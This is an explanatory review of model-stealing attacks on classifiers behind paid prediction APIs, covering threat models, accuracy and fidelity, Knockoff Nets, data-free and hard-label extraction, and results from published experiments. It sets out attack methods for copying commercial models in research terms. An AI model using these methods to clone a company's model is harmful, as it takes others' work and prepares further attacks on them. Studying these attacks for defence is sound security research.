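# Model stealing through prediction APIs: attacks that use probabilities and similar data, and why attacks with only labels and no data are harder

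## What model stealing is and what the attacker is assumed to have

Model stealing, or model extraction, means copying a private machine learning model by sending it inputs and reading its outputs. The attacker cannot see the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) or its training data. With enough outputs, though, an attacker can train a second model that behaves much like the first, and in some cases can calculate the first model's parameters.

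The usual target is a commercial service in which a company trains a model, keeps it on its own servers and charges customers for predictions. This is called machine learning as a service (MLaaS). *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2022) attributes the demand for such services to the large datasets, expert knowledge and computing power that a good model requires. These requirements also make a copy worth having. The private model under attack is the victim model, and the attacker's resulting model is the copy. Papers also call the victim model the "target" and the copy the "substitute", "clone" or "student".

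### A classifier behind a paid API

A service might sort photographs into ten classes, such as cat, dog, horse, ship and truck. A customer's program sends a photograph through the service's prediction API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another) and gets an answer back. Each such exchange is called a query. Queries have been cheap. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) recorded a minimum charge at Google of $0.50 per 1,000 queries.

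The model behind this service is a classifier, a function from inputs to classes. Today it would almost certainly be a neural network, which is made of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed non-linear function. Training sets the weights and biases, which are the model's parameters. The number and width of the layers make up the architecture.

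The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax then turns the ten logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{10} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a photograph of a cat produces a logit of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The exponentials are about 54.6 for cat, 20.1 for dog and 1 for each of the other eight classes, which add up to 82.7. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.660 for cat, 0.243 for dog and 0.012 for every other class. This full list is the soft label, while "cat" alone is the hard label, or top-1 label. If someone gradually altered the photograph until the hard label changed to "dog", it would have crossed the decision boundary, the surface in the space of all possible inputs where the predicted class changes.

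### Where the idea came from

Theorists studied the problem before there was a market for model predictions. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) traces it to 1991, when Baum published an algorithm that provably learned networks of up to four neurons using only the labels of chosen inputs.

The first attack with a practical target was on spam filters. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) considered a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of a message by a weight, adds up the results and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The attacker sees only the verdict, and starts with one message that the filter flags and one that it lets through. The attacker changes the features of the flagged message one at a time to match the other, until the verdict flips. The last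 feature changed must have a non-zero weight, and the direction of the change gives the weight's sign. Starting from a message very close to the threshold, the attacker then varies each remaining feature alone and notes how far it must move to flip the verdict; the larger the weight, the smaller the move. This yields all the weights up to a common scale, which no query could reveal, because doubling every weight and the threshold changes no verdict. The method needs features that vary continuously. For yes-or-no features, Lowd and Meek proved that even finding which ones matter is computationally intractable in general. The attacker's aim was to find the smallest change that would get a message through, rather than to copy the filter for its own sake.

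Tramèr and colleagues tested model stealing on the commercial prediction services of Amazon and BigML. They trained models in their own accounts, to stand in for a victim's, and attacked them through the public interface. On Amazon, they copied a digit classifier with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy matched the original on every input tested. Copying a decision tree on BigML took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. The Amazon attacks solved equations built from the probabilities returned with each prediction. When Tramèr and colleagues used only the labels, their copies still matched on more than 99 percent of inputs for several kinds of model, but the attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

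### What the attacker wants

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) divides attackers by motive, either theft or reconnaissance. A thief wants the model's abilities, either to avoid the fees or to sell a cheap rival service. For the ten-class service, a thief needs a copy that labels photographs well, and has no reason to reproduce the victim model's mistakes.

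An attacker doing reconnaissance wants a copy of the model to prepare another attack. One possibility is an attack with adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that cause a wrong prediction. Another is membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Both are easier for someone who can inspect the model's parameters, and the attacker can inspect the copy's. Matching the victim's mistakes matters a great deal here, because an altered photograph that fools the copy is useless if the victim classifies it correctly.

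The most demanding attackers try to recover the model's exact parameters, but queries cannot identify them because many sets of parameters produce identical outputs. For example, many networks use a non-linear function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. In such a network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. So does reordering the neurons within a layer. The most an attacker can achieve is what Jagielski and colleagues call functionally equivalent extraction, which produces a copy whose output equals the victim's on every possible input.

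### Accuracy and fidelity

Two measures correspond to the first two aims. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the copy classifies correctly. Fidelity is the share on which copy and victim give the same label, mistakes included. Call the victim $f$, the copy $g$ and the set of test inputs $T$, and let $y(x)$ be the true label of an input $x$. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{|\{x \in T : g(x) = y(x)\}|}{|T|}, \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{|\{x \in T : g(x) = f(x)\}|}{|T|},$$

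where the vertical bars stand for the number of inputs in a set.

Suppose the victim classifies 90 of 100 test photographs correctly. Copy A gets 84 of those 90 right. It also gets 8 of the victim's 10 failures right and repeats the victim's wrong label on the other 2. Its accuracy is 92 percent, and its fidelity, the share of photographs on which it gives the same label as the victim, is 86 percent. Copy B gets 88 of the 90 right and repeats 9 of the 10 wrong labels, with a different wrong label on the tenth. Its accuracy is 88 percent and its fidelity is 97 percent. A copy that made no mistakes would have a fidelity of 90 percent, because it would disagree with the victim on the 10 photographs the victim gets wrong. An attacker who wants to use the copy in place of the victim would prefer A, while one who wants to use it to plan further attacks on the victim would prefer B.

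Fidelity depends on the inputs used to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a clothing classifier on the victim's own training images, which is about the best position an attacker can have. The copies' fidelity was 93.4 percent on ordinary test images, 67.1 percent on adversarial examples and 60.2 percent on random noise. Randomness in training, such as in the starting weights, was enough to keep the copies from matching the victim.

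Copies with similarly high fidelity can also differ from one another. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) stole a classifier that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. In each run, they made 5,000 variants of the stolen copy by randomly switching off a few of its neurons. The variants kept similar fidelity, but in the runs with the fewest neurons off, between 20 and 74 percent of people got a different prediction from at least one variant than from the unmodified copy. This range makes the variants seem more different than they are, because one differing prediction among 5,000 is enough to count a person. The variant that differed most from the unmodified copy did so on 8 to 10 percent of people, which is a fairer guide and still a lot if the predictions decide loans.

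When attackers want the copy for crafting adversarial examples, a third measure is transferability, the share of adversarial examples made with the copy that also fool the victim. Transferability is hard to compare across papers because they allow different amounts of alteration to the inputs, and larger alterations fool more models whatever the quality of the copy. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) found that the maximum alteration ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 across 12 papers that reported transferability.

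### Four assumptions about the attacker

A threat model describes what an attacker knows and can do. For model stealing, it has four main parts: what each answer contains, what data the attacker holds, how many queries the attacker can make, and what the attacker knows about the architecture. Oliynyk and colleagues examined 47 papers on image classifiers in 2025. Only a minority stated their threat model explicitly, and some of those then ran experiments under different conditions.

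**Outputs.** Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels of output. The table shows what each would give the attacker for the cat photograph.

| Level | What the service returns | Answer for the cat photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top label only | cat |
| 2 | Top label and its score | cat 0.660 |
| 3 | The *k* highest labels and their scores (here *k* = 2) | cat 0.660, dog 0.243 |
| 4 | Scores for all classes | cat 0.660, dog 0.243, the other eight 0.012 each |
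| 5 | Raw logits for all classes | cat 4, dog 3, the other eight 0 each |

Level 1 is the hard-label setting and level 4 the soft-label setting. As Carlini and colleagues note, a hard label carries one bit of information per query when there are two classes; with ten classes it carries at most about 3.3 bits. The logits at level 5 give the attacker slightly more information than the probabilities at level 4, because raising all ten logits by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. Some services also return an explanation, such as a map of the image regions that most influenced the prediction, which gives the attacker information outside the five levels.

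**Data.** The second scale concerns the inputs the attacker already holds. Oliynyk and colleagues use four levels:

- *Original* data comes from the same source as the victim's training data. Another common name is in-distribution data.
- *Same-problem* data has the same subject but a different source. For the ten-class service this could be pictures of cats, ships and trucks from a web search.
- *Unrelated* data has a different subject, such as photographs of food or handwritten digits.
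- With *no* data, the attacker has to make up every input. The tool for this is usually a generator, a network that turns random numbers into synthetic images.

Proxy data are inputs that replace the training data the attacker lacks, whether those inputs come from the same problem or are unrelated to it. *DiMEx (2026)* treats the need for suitable proxy data as a severe limitation in fields such as medical imaging and finance.

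Most papers call an attack data-free if it queries the victim only with synthetic inputs, but they differ on what the attacker may use to make those inputs. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) lets its generator learn from public images that may be unrelated to the victim's task. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is not truly data-free, and uses no natural images. Oliynyk and colleagues count both attacks as data-free because neither trains the copy on real images. They acknowledge that an attacker who has images for training a generator could send those images to the victim instead.

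The **query budget** is the maximum number of inputs the attacker may send. Budgets in the 47 papers range from under 10,000 to over a million, but an attack may have stopped improving well before it reached its budget.

An attacker who trains a copy of a model can use any reasonable network without knowing the victim's architecture, though *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites evidence that knowing the architecture raises fidelity. Until recently, attacks that recover exact parameters did require this knowledge. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave the first working attacks on deep networks that do not require it, for fully connected ReLU networks that return raw outputs. The attacker guesses a layer's width, starting from one neuron, and runs part of the usual recovery on each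 guess. If the guess is three neurons too large, for example, the weights recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros, which reveals the true width.

Attackers on image classifiers often start with a network already trained on ImageNet, a public collection of about a million photographs. Threat models rarely mention this advantage, and many papers don't say whether their attacks had it. An attack that seems to need little data may owe part of its success to the ImageNet photographs.

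### The standard setting and the hardest one

Outputs and data together form a grid. The version below leaves out levels 2 and 3 and places a few of the attacks above.

| Attacker's data | Top label only | All probabilities | Raw logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | **Standard setting**: Jagielski and colleagues | |
| Same problem | | **Standard setting** | |
| Unrelated | Sanyal and colleagues | | |
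| None | **Hardest setting**: Yuan and colleagues | Tramèr and colleagues, on simple models | Shen and colleagues |

In the standard setting, the service returns soft labels (class probabilities) and the attacker has data like the victim's. Yuan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most research assumed this setting. In the hardest setting, the service returns only one label per query, and the attacker has no images and doesn't know what the victim's images look like.

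Many papers study attacks outside the "standard" setting. In their 2025 count, Oliynyk and colleagues split the field into 24 cells by data, output and architecture, and a quarter of the cells were empty. The fullest cell, with at most 11 papers, combined hard labels, unrelated data and a copy whose architecture differed from the victim's. Same-problem data was the least studied of the four levels of data, although they think it may be the most realistic for image classifiers. They argue that two attacks can be compared fairly only if they fall in the same cell.

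### Two meanings of "distribution-free"

Papers sometimes call the hardest setting distribution-free, meaning that the attacker does not know which inputs are typical, rare or absent in the victim's data. The term has an older, different meaning in learning theory.

The older use goes back to Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of learning, "probably approximately correct" or PAC learning. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, gives the definition. A learner receives examples drawn at random from a distribution $D$, each with its correct label $f(x)$, where $f$ belongs to some class of functions known in advance. The learner must produce a hypothesis $h$ such that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

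$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[h(x) \neq f(x)] \leq \varepsilon.$$

The guarantee is distribution-free if it holds for every possible distribution $D$. The learner does not know $D$ here either, but it gets examples from $D$ and is tested on inputs from the same $D$. An attacker without data gets no such examples, so a distribution-free guarantee in Valiant's sense does not help.

The attacker can instead choose which inputs to query. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) identifies this with query synthesis, a branch of learning theory in which the learner may ask for the label of any input, including ones that would never occur naturally. Choosing the inputs can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. For example, suppose a learner wants to find the point on a line where labels switch from negative to positive, with an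 error of $\varepsilon$. It needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ random examples, but only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ queries if it picks the points by repeatedly halving the interval. An error of one in a thousand takes about ten queries this way.

An image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours is a list of 3,072 numbers, and nearly all such lists look like static. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difficulty this creates for an attacker with a straight decision boundary in two dimensions, where only the middle stretch matters for the task. If the same line continues on both sides, two queries anywhere are enough to determine it. If the boundary follows a different line on each side, an attacker who cannot tell which stretch matters has to map all three, which takes at least six queries. With further bends on either side it takes at least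 ten, even though the middle stretch is the same. These boundaries are invented examples, and a real network may well behave similarly on relevant and irrelevant inputs, in which case the attacker still learns something from irrelevant queries. If it does not, guessing blindly is hopeless, because the chance of a random input landing in the relevant region is tiny. Shafran and colleagues put it at one in ten million for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten classes.

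## Training a copy on similar data, and how much the data matters

An attacker who has photographs similar to those the victim model was trained on can use them as relevant queries. The attacker then trains the copy with ordinary supervised learning, using the victim's outputs in place of human labels. Attackers with worse data follow the same procedure, but their queries are less relevant.

### The standard attack, step by step

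The attacker first gathers inputs, which need no labels. For the ten-class photo service, these might be photographs from a web search or a public research collection. The attacker's program then sends each photograph to the API and saves the answer with it. Researchers call the resulting list of photographs and answers the transfer set. In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker sends no more queries after this and does the remaining work on their own computers.

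Next the attacker chooses an architecture for the copy, often starting with weights already trained on ImageNet, and trains it on the transfer set. The training program takes a small batch of photographs, computes the copy's answers, uses a loss function to measure how far they are from the saved answers, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. It goes through the whole transfer set many times. Atli, Szyller and colleagues used 100 passes in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019).

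The loss depends on what the service returns. If it returns soft labels, write $p_k$ for the victim's probability for class $k$ and $q_k$ for the copy's. The usual measure of the distance between the two lists is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{k} p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k} = \sum_{k} p_k \log p_k - \sum_{k} p_k \log q_k$$

It is zero when the lists are identical and positive otherwise. The first sum on the right depends only on the victim, so training the copy cannot change it. Minimising the divergence therefore comes to the same thing as minimising $-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$, the cross-entropy. If the service returns only a hard label $c$, the attacker treats it as a probability of 1 for class $c$ and 0 for the rest, and the cross-entropy shrinks to a single term:

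$$L_{\text{hard}} = -\log q_c$$

For the cat photograph, the victim's probabilities were 0.660 for cat, 0.243 for dog and 0.012 for each other class. Suppose the copy gives 0.66 to cat, 0.02 to dog and 0.04 to each of the rest. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.49 because the copy's probability for dog is far too low, and training on soft labels would correct this. The hard-label loss is 0.42, and would be the same if the copy matched the victim on every class. Training on the hard label only pushes the probability for cat towards 1.

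Baltz and colleagues still used this procedure in 2026 as one of their two test attacks. The other was Knockoff Nets, a 2018 version that showed how well an attacker could copy a model using photographs unlike the model's training data.

### Knockoff Nets

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, assumed an attacker who sees full probability vectors but knows nothing about the victim's training data or architecture, or even what its classes mean. They trained four victim models, all ResNet-34 networks that started from ImageNet weights. They then trained copies with the same architecture and starting weights, using 60,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs as queries. For comparison, they trained other copies on the victims' own training images.

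| Victim's task | Classes | Classes also in ImageNet | Victim's accuracy | Copy, victim's own images | Copy, ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 256 | 42% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 75.4% |
| Bird species | 200 | 1% | 76.5% | 70.3% | 68.0% |
| Indoor scenes | 67 | 15% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 66.5% |
| Diabetic eye disease, by severity | 5 | 0% | 58.1% | 54.3% | 47.7% |

The ImageNet copies kept between 82 and 96 percent of the victims' accuracy. The eye-disease figure is less impressive than it looks, because guessing among five equally common grades would be right 20 percent of the time. The bird result is striking because the copy learned to tell 200 species apart even though almost none of them are ImageNet classes, so most query images had no correct answer among the victim's classes.

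Many of the pairs in the transfer set made no sense to a human. The object classifier had a class for Homer Simpson, and the ImageNet photographs it assigned to that class had nothing to do with him. The copy still recognised test images of Homer Simpson, and when it misclassified one, it predicted "Superman". A probability vector for an irrelevant photograph evidently contains some information about which visual features the victim associates with which class.

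Orekondy and colleagues also tried to choose the queries better. Their learned strategy uses the labels that come with the attacker's own collection, such as ImageNet's 1,000 classes, arranged in a tree with broad groups at the top. Each label or group $z$ has a score $H(z)$. The program walks down the tree, choosing each branch with probability

$$\pi(z) = \frac{e^{H(z)}}{\sum_{z'} e^{H(z')}},$$

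where the sum runs over the branches at that point. At the bottom it draws photographs with the chosen label, queries the victim, and computes a reward $r$ from the answer. It then changes the score of each branch it took by $\alpha (r - \bar r)(1 - \pi(z))$, where $\bar r$ is the average of recent rewards and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Labels that earn more than the average come up more often.

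They tried three rewards. The first is the gap between the victim's two highest probabilities (0.417 for the cat photograph), on the theory that a victim is most confident about the kind of image it was built for. The second favours classes that have been rare in recent answers. The third is the copy's current loss on the photograph, which favours images the copy still gets wrong.

The learned strategy helped much more when the attacker's collection included the victims' training images. When Orekondy and colleagues put those images in a pool of 2.2 million, the strategy needed 10,000 queries to reach the accuracy on birds that random choice reached with 60,000. With ImageNet alone, it raised the bird copy's accuracy from 68.0 to 69.7 percent and the indoor copy's from 66.5 to 69.9, but lowered the eye-disease copy's from 47.7 to 44.6. The eye-disease victim gave high-confidence predictions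 for every image, relevant or not, so the rewards carried little information.

The attack also worked on a commercial service that describes faces. That service returned nothing for images without a face, so the attacker did have to know the subject in this case, and Orekondy and colleagues used two public collections of faces. For $30 in queries, they obtained copies that performed 76 to 82 percent as well as the service. They had no access to the service's test data, so they scored the copies against the service's own answers, which they screened by hand. The scores are therefore closer to a measure of fidelity than of accuracy.

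Atli and colleagues repeated the experiments with 100,000 ImageNet queries and largely confirmed the results. They also copied a CIFAR-10 classifier, and the copy reached 88.2 percent accuracy, compared with the victim's 94.6 percent. The victim classified few of the ImageNet photographs as "deer" or "horse", so the copy learned these classes less well. It recognised only 79 percent of horses, while the victim recognised 96 percent.

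Their other tests show that the attack relied on varied queries. When they queried the other victims with retina scans instead of ImageNet, the copies' accuracy fell to between 3.9 and 41.9 percent. "Unrelated" photographs work if they are varied enough to include most of what the victim responds to, and ImageNet has a million photographs of a thousand kinds of object. In the original experiment, both the copy and the victim also started from weights trained on ImageNet.

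### What the victim's own data is worth

Knockoff Nets suggests that an attacker doesn't need the victim's training data. Shafran and colleagues came to nearly the opposite view by varying how much of that data the attacker has. Their simplest attacker has a random subset of the victim's training set, queries the victim with only that subset, and trains on the full probability vectors it returns. Other attackers add other inputs to the same subset until the number of queries equals the size of the victim's training set.

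The two main tasks in these experiments were CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs, and MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

| Share of training data the attacker holds | Copy's accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Copy's accuracy, MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.21% | 77.85% |
| 50% | 92.09% | 81.94% |
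| Victim, for comparison | 95.54% | 83.64% |

A tenth of the data was enough to train a usable copy, and half of it brought the copy within 3.5 points of the victim on photographs and 1.7 on sentences. On two easier tasks, reading house numbers and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, 5 percent of the data was enough. Using a smaller or larger victim network for CIFAR-10 made almost no difference.

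Other inputs helped mainly when the attacker had very little original data. An attacker with 1 percent of CIFAR-10 (500 photographs) who used pictures of house numbers for the remaining 49,500 queries got a copy with 75.33 percent accuracy, close to the accuracy from 5,000 original photographs alone. For an attacker with half the training set, none of the additions raised accuracy by more than 1.4 percent. Shafran and colleagues found the same pattern when they added ImageNet photographs to attacks on the object, bird and indoor-scene classifiers from Knockoff Nets.

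Shafran and colleagues conclude that having in-distribution data matters more than anything else the attacker does, including how the queries are chosen. Their results support this for attackers who have a few thousand of the victim's own photographs, but are weaker evidence about attackers who have none. The Knockoff Nets copies of the same classifiers are still good without those photographs.

### When irrelevant queries are useless

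The two results are consistent if irrelevant queries help only when the victim behaves similarly on relevant and irrelevant inputs, as Shafran and colleagues' example with the straight decision boundary illustrates. The query counts in that example come from the number of unknowns. A single line through the origin has one unknown, its slope. Each further line adds a slope and an intercept, so one new line on each side makes five unknowns and two on each side make nine. With nine unknowns, the attacker has to spend queries on all of them, although eight don't help.

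An attacker who does not know the relevant region of the input space wastes queries outside it. Let $\rho$ be the share of queries that fall inside the region, and suppose that the rest provide no useful information. Then only $\rho B$ of $B$ queries are useful. With the original data, $\rho$ is 1. If $\rho$ were one in ten million, the figure that Shafran and colleagues give for random images and a CIFAR-10 classifier, 20 million queries would yield two useful answers.

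That figure is much less reliable than it looks. Shafran and colleagues could not measure relevance directly, so they counted an image as relevant if the victim gave some class a probability above 90 percent. They first made the victim less confident by dividing its logits by 2 (a softmax temperature of 2). For the cat photograph, this lowers the cat's probability from 0.660 to 0.372. Without the division, 59 percent of random images pass the same test. Neural networks are often confident about noise, so neither number can be the true share of random images that resemble photographs. That share is surely tiny, but the experiment does not measure it.

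The more important assumption is that irrelevant queries teach nothing. For ordinary classifiers this is false, as the bird copy shows. Shafran and colleagues therefore built victims for which it is closer to true, by altering the answers outside the data distribution:

1. The altered victim computes the original model's answer and checks its confidence, again with the logits divided by 2. If the confidence is above a threshold, the customer gets the original answer.
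2. Otherwise the program compares the query with 50 reference points, five for each class, which represent typical groups of training photographs, and finds the nearest one.
3. It replaces that point's class with a different class, according to a fixed list of swaps.
4. It then draws a realistic set of scores for the new class and returns those.

The false answers look like real ones, and similar images tend to get the same false class, so there is a pattern to learn, though it is unrelated to the victim's real task. Copies learned this pattern, agreeing with the false answers more often than the 10 percent expected by chance.

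Against these victims, the benefit of extra queries mostly disappeared. On CIFAR-10, attackers who added images of house numbers, or 20 million synthetic images from a generator, got copies about as accurate as those made without extra queries, and sometimes less accurate. On MNLI, extra queries made of real English words lost less of their benefit. They share much of their vocabulary with the real task, so the victim returned confident, genuine predictions for many of them.

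The stricter versions of this test also made the victim less accurate. At a threshold of 75 percent, 7.4 percent of genuine test photographs received false answers, and the victim's accuracy fell from 95.5 to 91.4 percent. It fell to 60.4 percent at a threshold of 95 percent, and to 2.3 percent at a threshold of 99 percent, which is worse than guessing. A copy of a model that misclassifies nearly everything will be poor whatever the attacker queries, so only the lower thresholds are very informative about irrelevant data. Shafran and colleagues present the construction as a measurement tool, not a defence.

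Shafran and colleagues also argue that an attacker who could reliably pick out the relevant inputs would hardly need to steal the model. They rely on an earlier proof about adversarial examples, which implies that anyone who can robustly detect out-of-place inputs, and who knows the labels, can already classify. They accept that the argument depends on knowing the labels. Someone who can easily recognise a bird in a photograph but cannot name its species can collect excellent queries for a bird classifier and still need the victim model to label them.

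### Same subject, different source

Most attackers know what the service does and collect images that suit its task, rather than using the victim's training images or random photographs. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, tested this case with a service that returns only hard labels. Their strongest victim model was a ResNet-34 that started from ImageNet weights and reached 97.14 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The copy was a ResNet-18, a smaller network that also started from ImageNet weights.

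The queries came from three sources. The original data was CIFAR-10. The same-problem data was CINIC-10, a larger public collection with the same ten classes. The third source, for an attacker without photographs, was a set of images generated with Stable Diffusion, a public model that produces pictures from written descriptions. The table gives the copy's fidelity on the CIFAR-10 test set.

| Queries | Original (CIFAR-10) | Same problem (CINIC-10) | Generated images |
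|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.68% | 73.41% | 67.10% |
| 5,000 | 88.94% | 84.06% | 72.14% |
| 10,000 | 92.31% | 86.38% | 70.63% |
| 20,000 | 94.13% | 89.12% | 69.16% |
| 45,000 | 95.44% | 91.76% | 74.00% |

Other photographs for the same classification problem are a surprisingly good substitute for the originals. An attacker needs 45,000 of them to match slightly fewer than 10,000 originals, but can usually find more photographs. The CINIC-10 result may somewhat overstate how well the substitute works, because the dataset's standard release includes the CIFAR-10 images and Oliynyk and colleagues do not mention removing them.

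A copy trained on a thousand original photographs did better than one trained on 45,000 generated images, by more than eight points, and adding generated images beyond 5,000 queries hardly helped. The attacker also had to know the class names to generate the images this way. Oliynyk and colleagues wrote a description for each of the ten classes, such as "cat photo", and when the pictures came out too similar, they asked for swans, owls and some thirty other kinds of bird, or for horses in five colours.

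Choosing which images to send to the victim recovered part of the loss. Oliynyk and colleagues used active learning, which trains the copy in rounds and sends the victim the images nearest to the copy's current decision boundary, while avoiding near-duplicates. With 10,000 generated images chosen this way, fidelity rose from 70.63 to 75.61 percent, which was higher than with all 45,000 images and no selection. With 5,000 queries, active learning made the copy about two points worse, perhaps because the early copy was too inaccurate to be a good basis for choosing images.

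More data can also make up for less relevant data, which makes some older comparisons misleading. According to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), the Copycat CNN attack showed that even random data, meaning randomly collected photographs, can be enough. Oliynyk and colleagues list its accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 94 percent with 3.4 million unrelated photographs and 90 percent with 269,000 photographs from the same problem, so the higher accuracy took more than twelve times as many queries.

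### What pretrained weights contribute

All the ResNet-18 copies in the table began with ImageNet weights. A network with these weights already responds to edges, textures, fur, wheels and other features that distinguish objects in photographs, so the attacker only has to teach it how the victim classifies those objects. Oliynyk and colleagues also trained copies from scratch, using a compact architecture called SimpleNet. Copies of the same victim had the following fidelity.

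| Queries | SimpleNet, from scratch | ResNet-18, ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original | 48.16% | 82.68% |
| 45,000 original | 90.33% | 95.44% |
| 1,000 generated | 23.57% | 67.10% |
| 45,000 generated | 51.01% | 74.00% |

The two architectures also differ, so not all of the gap is due to the weights. But the gap shrinks from 34 points to 5 as the original photographs become plentiful, as one would expect if the ImageNet weights were making up for missing data. Much of the apparent success with almost no data therefore comes from the pretrained weights the attacker downloaded. With 1,000 generated images, the copy trained from scratch is barely more than twice as accurate as random guessing, while the pretrained copy matches the victim's label two times in three.

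The victim's starting weights matter too. Atli and colleagues copied a traffic-sign classifier that had started from ImageNet weights, and the copy reached 94.8 percent accuracy against the victim's 98.1. When the victim was a small network with no pretraining, its accuracy was 91.5 percent and the copy's was only 54.5. They changed the architecture and the training method together, and they queried with ImageNet photographs, so several things could explain the drop. Oliynyk and colleagues kept the victim's architecture the same. With 45,000 original photographs as queries, their ResNet-18 copy had 95.44 percent fidelity to a pretrained ResNet-34 and 93.40 percent to a ResNet-34 trained from scratch. Good queries remove most of the difference that Atli and colleagues saw.

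The result reverses for a copy trained from scratch on generated images. A SimpleNet copy reached 68.35 percent fidelity against a SimpleNet victim and 51.01 percent against the pretrained ResNet-34, although the ResNet-34 was the more accurate victim. Oliynyk and colleagues advise attackers to train the copy the same way as the victim, which is sensible if the attackers can find out how the victim was trained.

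### Attackers with simple data overrate their copy

An attacker cannot measure fidelity on the victim's test set, so they have to estimate it on a held-back part of the transfer set. Oliynyk and colleagues held back 5,000 images from each source and compared fidelity on those images with fidelity on the victim's test set.

With generated images, the copy agreed with the victim on 97.50 percent of the held-back images but only 74.00 percent of the real test photographs. The held-back images come from the same generator as the training images and are just as easy to classify, since each shows a single whole animal, in focus, in one of a few typical poses. High agreement on them shows that the copy has learned to classify generated images. With CINIC-10, the held-back images instead underestimated agreement on the test photographs, at 83.48 percent compared with 91.76 percent, because CINIC-10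 is harder to classify than CIFAR-10.

This also gives the attacker no way to tell when to stop or change course. As the number of generated images grew from 1,000 to 45,000, agreement on held-back images rose from 95.50 to 97.50 percent, while real fidelity rose from 67 to 72 percent, fell to 69 and then rose to 74. The copy would have looked nearly perfect to the attacker throughout, and an attacker who sold it as a rival service would learn of its errors from customers.

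### Is the victim only a labelling oracle?

Shafran and colleagues conclude that once an attacker has some in-distribution data, the victim serves only as a "labeling oracle". It supplies the class of each example, as a hired human could, and reveals little else about its decision boundaries. They trained copies on the same examples with the victim's soft labels, its hard labels or the dataset's true labels. On both CIFAR-10 and MNLI, the copies were almost equally accurate, and with 30 percent of the training data they also learned equally fast. If they are right, a company that sells a photo classifier mostly risks losing its labels, which for everyday photographs are cheap to buy elsewhere.

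In one experiment by Oliynyk and colleagues, a ResNet-34 copy of the SimpleNet victim was more accurate than the victim, at 96.29 percent compared with 91.76 percent. The attacker trained the copy on 45,000 original photographs with hard labels, starting with better weights and a larger network than the victim's owner had.

But the test favours the conclusion, because the photographs came from the victim's own training set. Large networks usually fit their training sets almost perfectly, so on these photographs the victim's hard labels nearly match the true labels, and its soft labels put nearly all the probability on one class. Copies trained on these different labels would therefore differ little. Photographs the victim had not been trained on would have been a harder test.

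Shafran and colleagues show in an appendix that the claim fails when the attacker's data is poor. An attacker who had 1 percent of CIFAR-10 and used random noise for the remaining queries got a copy with 26.43 percent accuracy from hard labels and 47.24 percent from soft labels. When images of house numbers replaced the noise, the accuracies were 68.14 and 75.33 percent. With 10 percent of the training data plus noise, soft labels added only 1.25 percentage points. Human labellers could not have replaced the victim for the noise images, because random noise has no true label.

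It also fails when there are many classes. Atli and colleagues queried their victims with ImageNet photographs and compared copies trained on soft and hard labels:

| Victim | Classes | Copy, soft labels | Copy, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| General objects | 256 | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Bird species | 200 | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.1% | 53.6% |
| Diabetic eye disease | 5 | 59.3% | 54.7% |

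The number of classes does not fully explain the loss, since traffic signs lost less than CIFAR-10. The size of the loss is also uncertain. Orekondy and colleagues found a milder loss for general objects, with hard labels keeping 76 to 84 percent of the accuracy, and the soft-label bird copy here is 16 points worse than the one in Atli and colleagues' own main experiment, a difference they do not explain. The direction is more consistent. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 papers and report that every one that compared the two outputs found probabilities better. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports an exception, in which copies trained on badly mismatched data reached 34.69 percent with soft labels and 36.32 percent with hard ones, both far below the victim's 85.72 percent.

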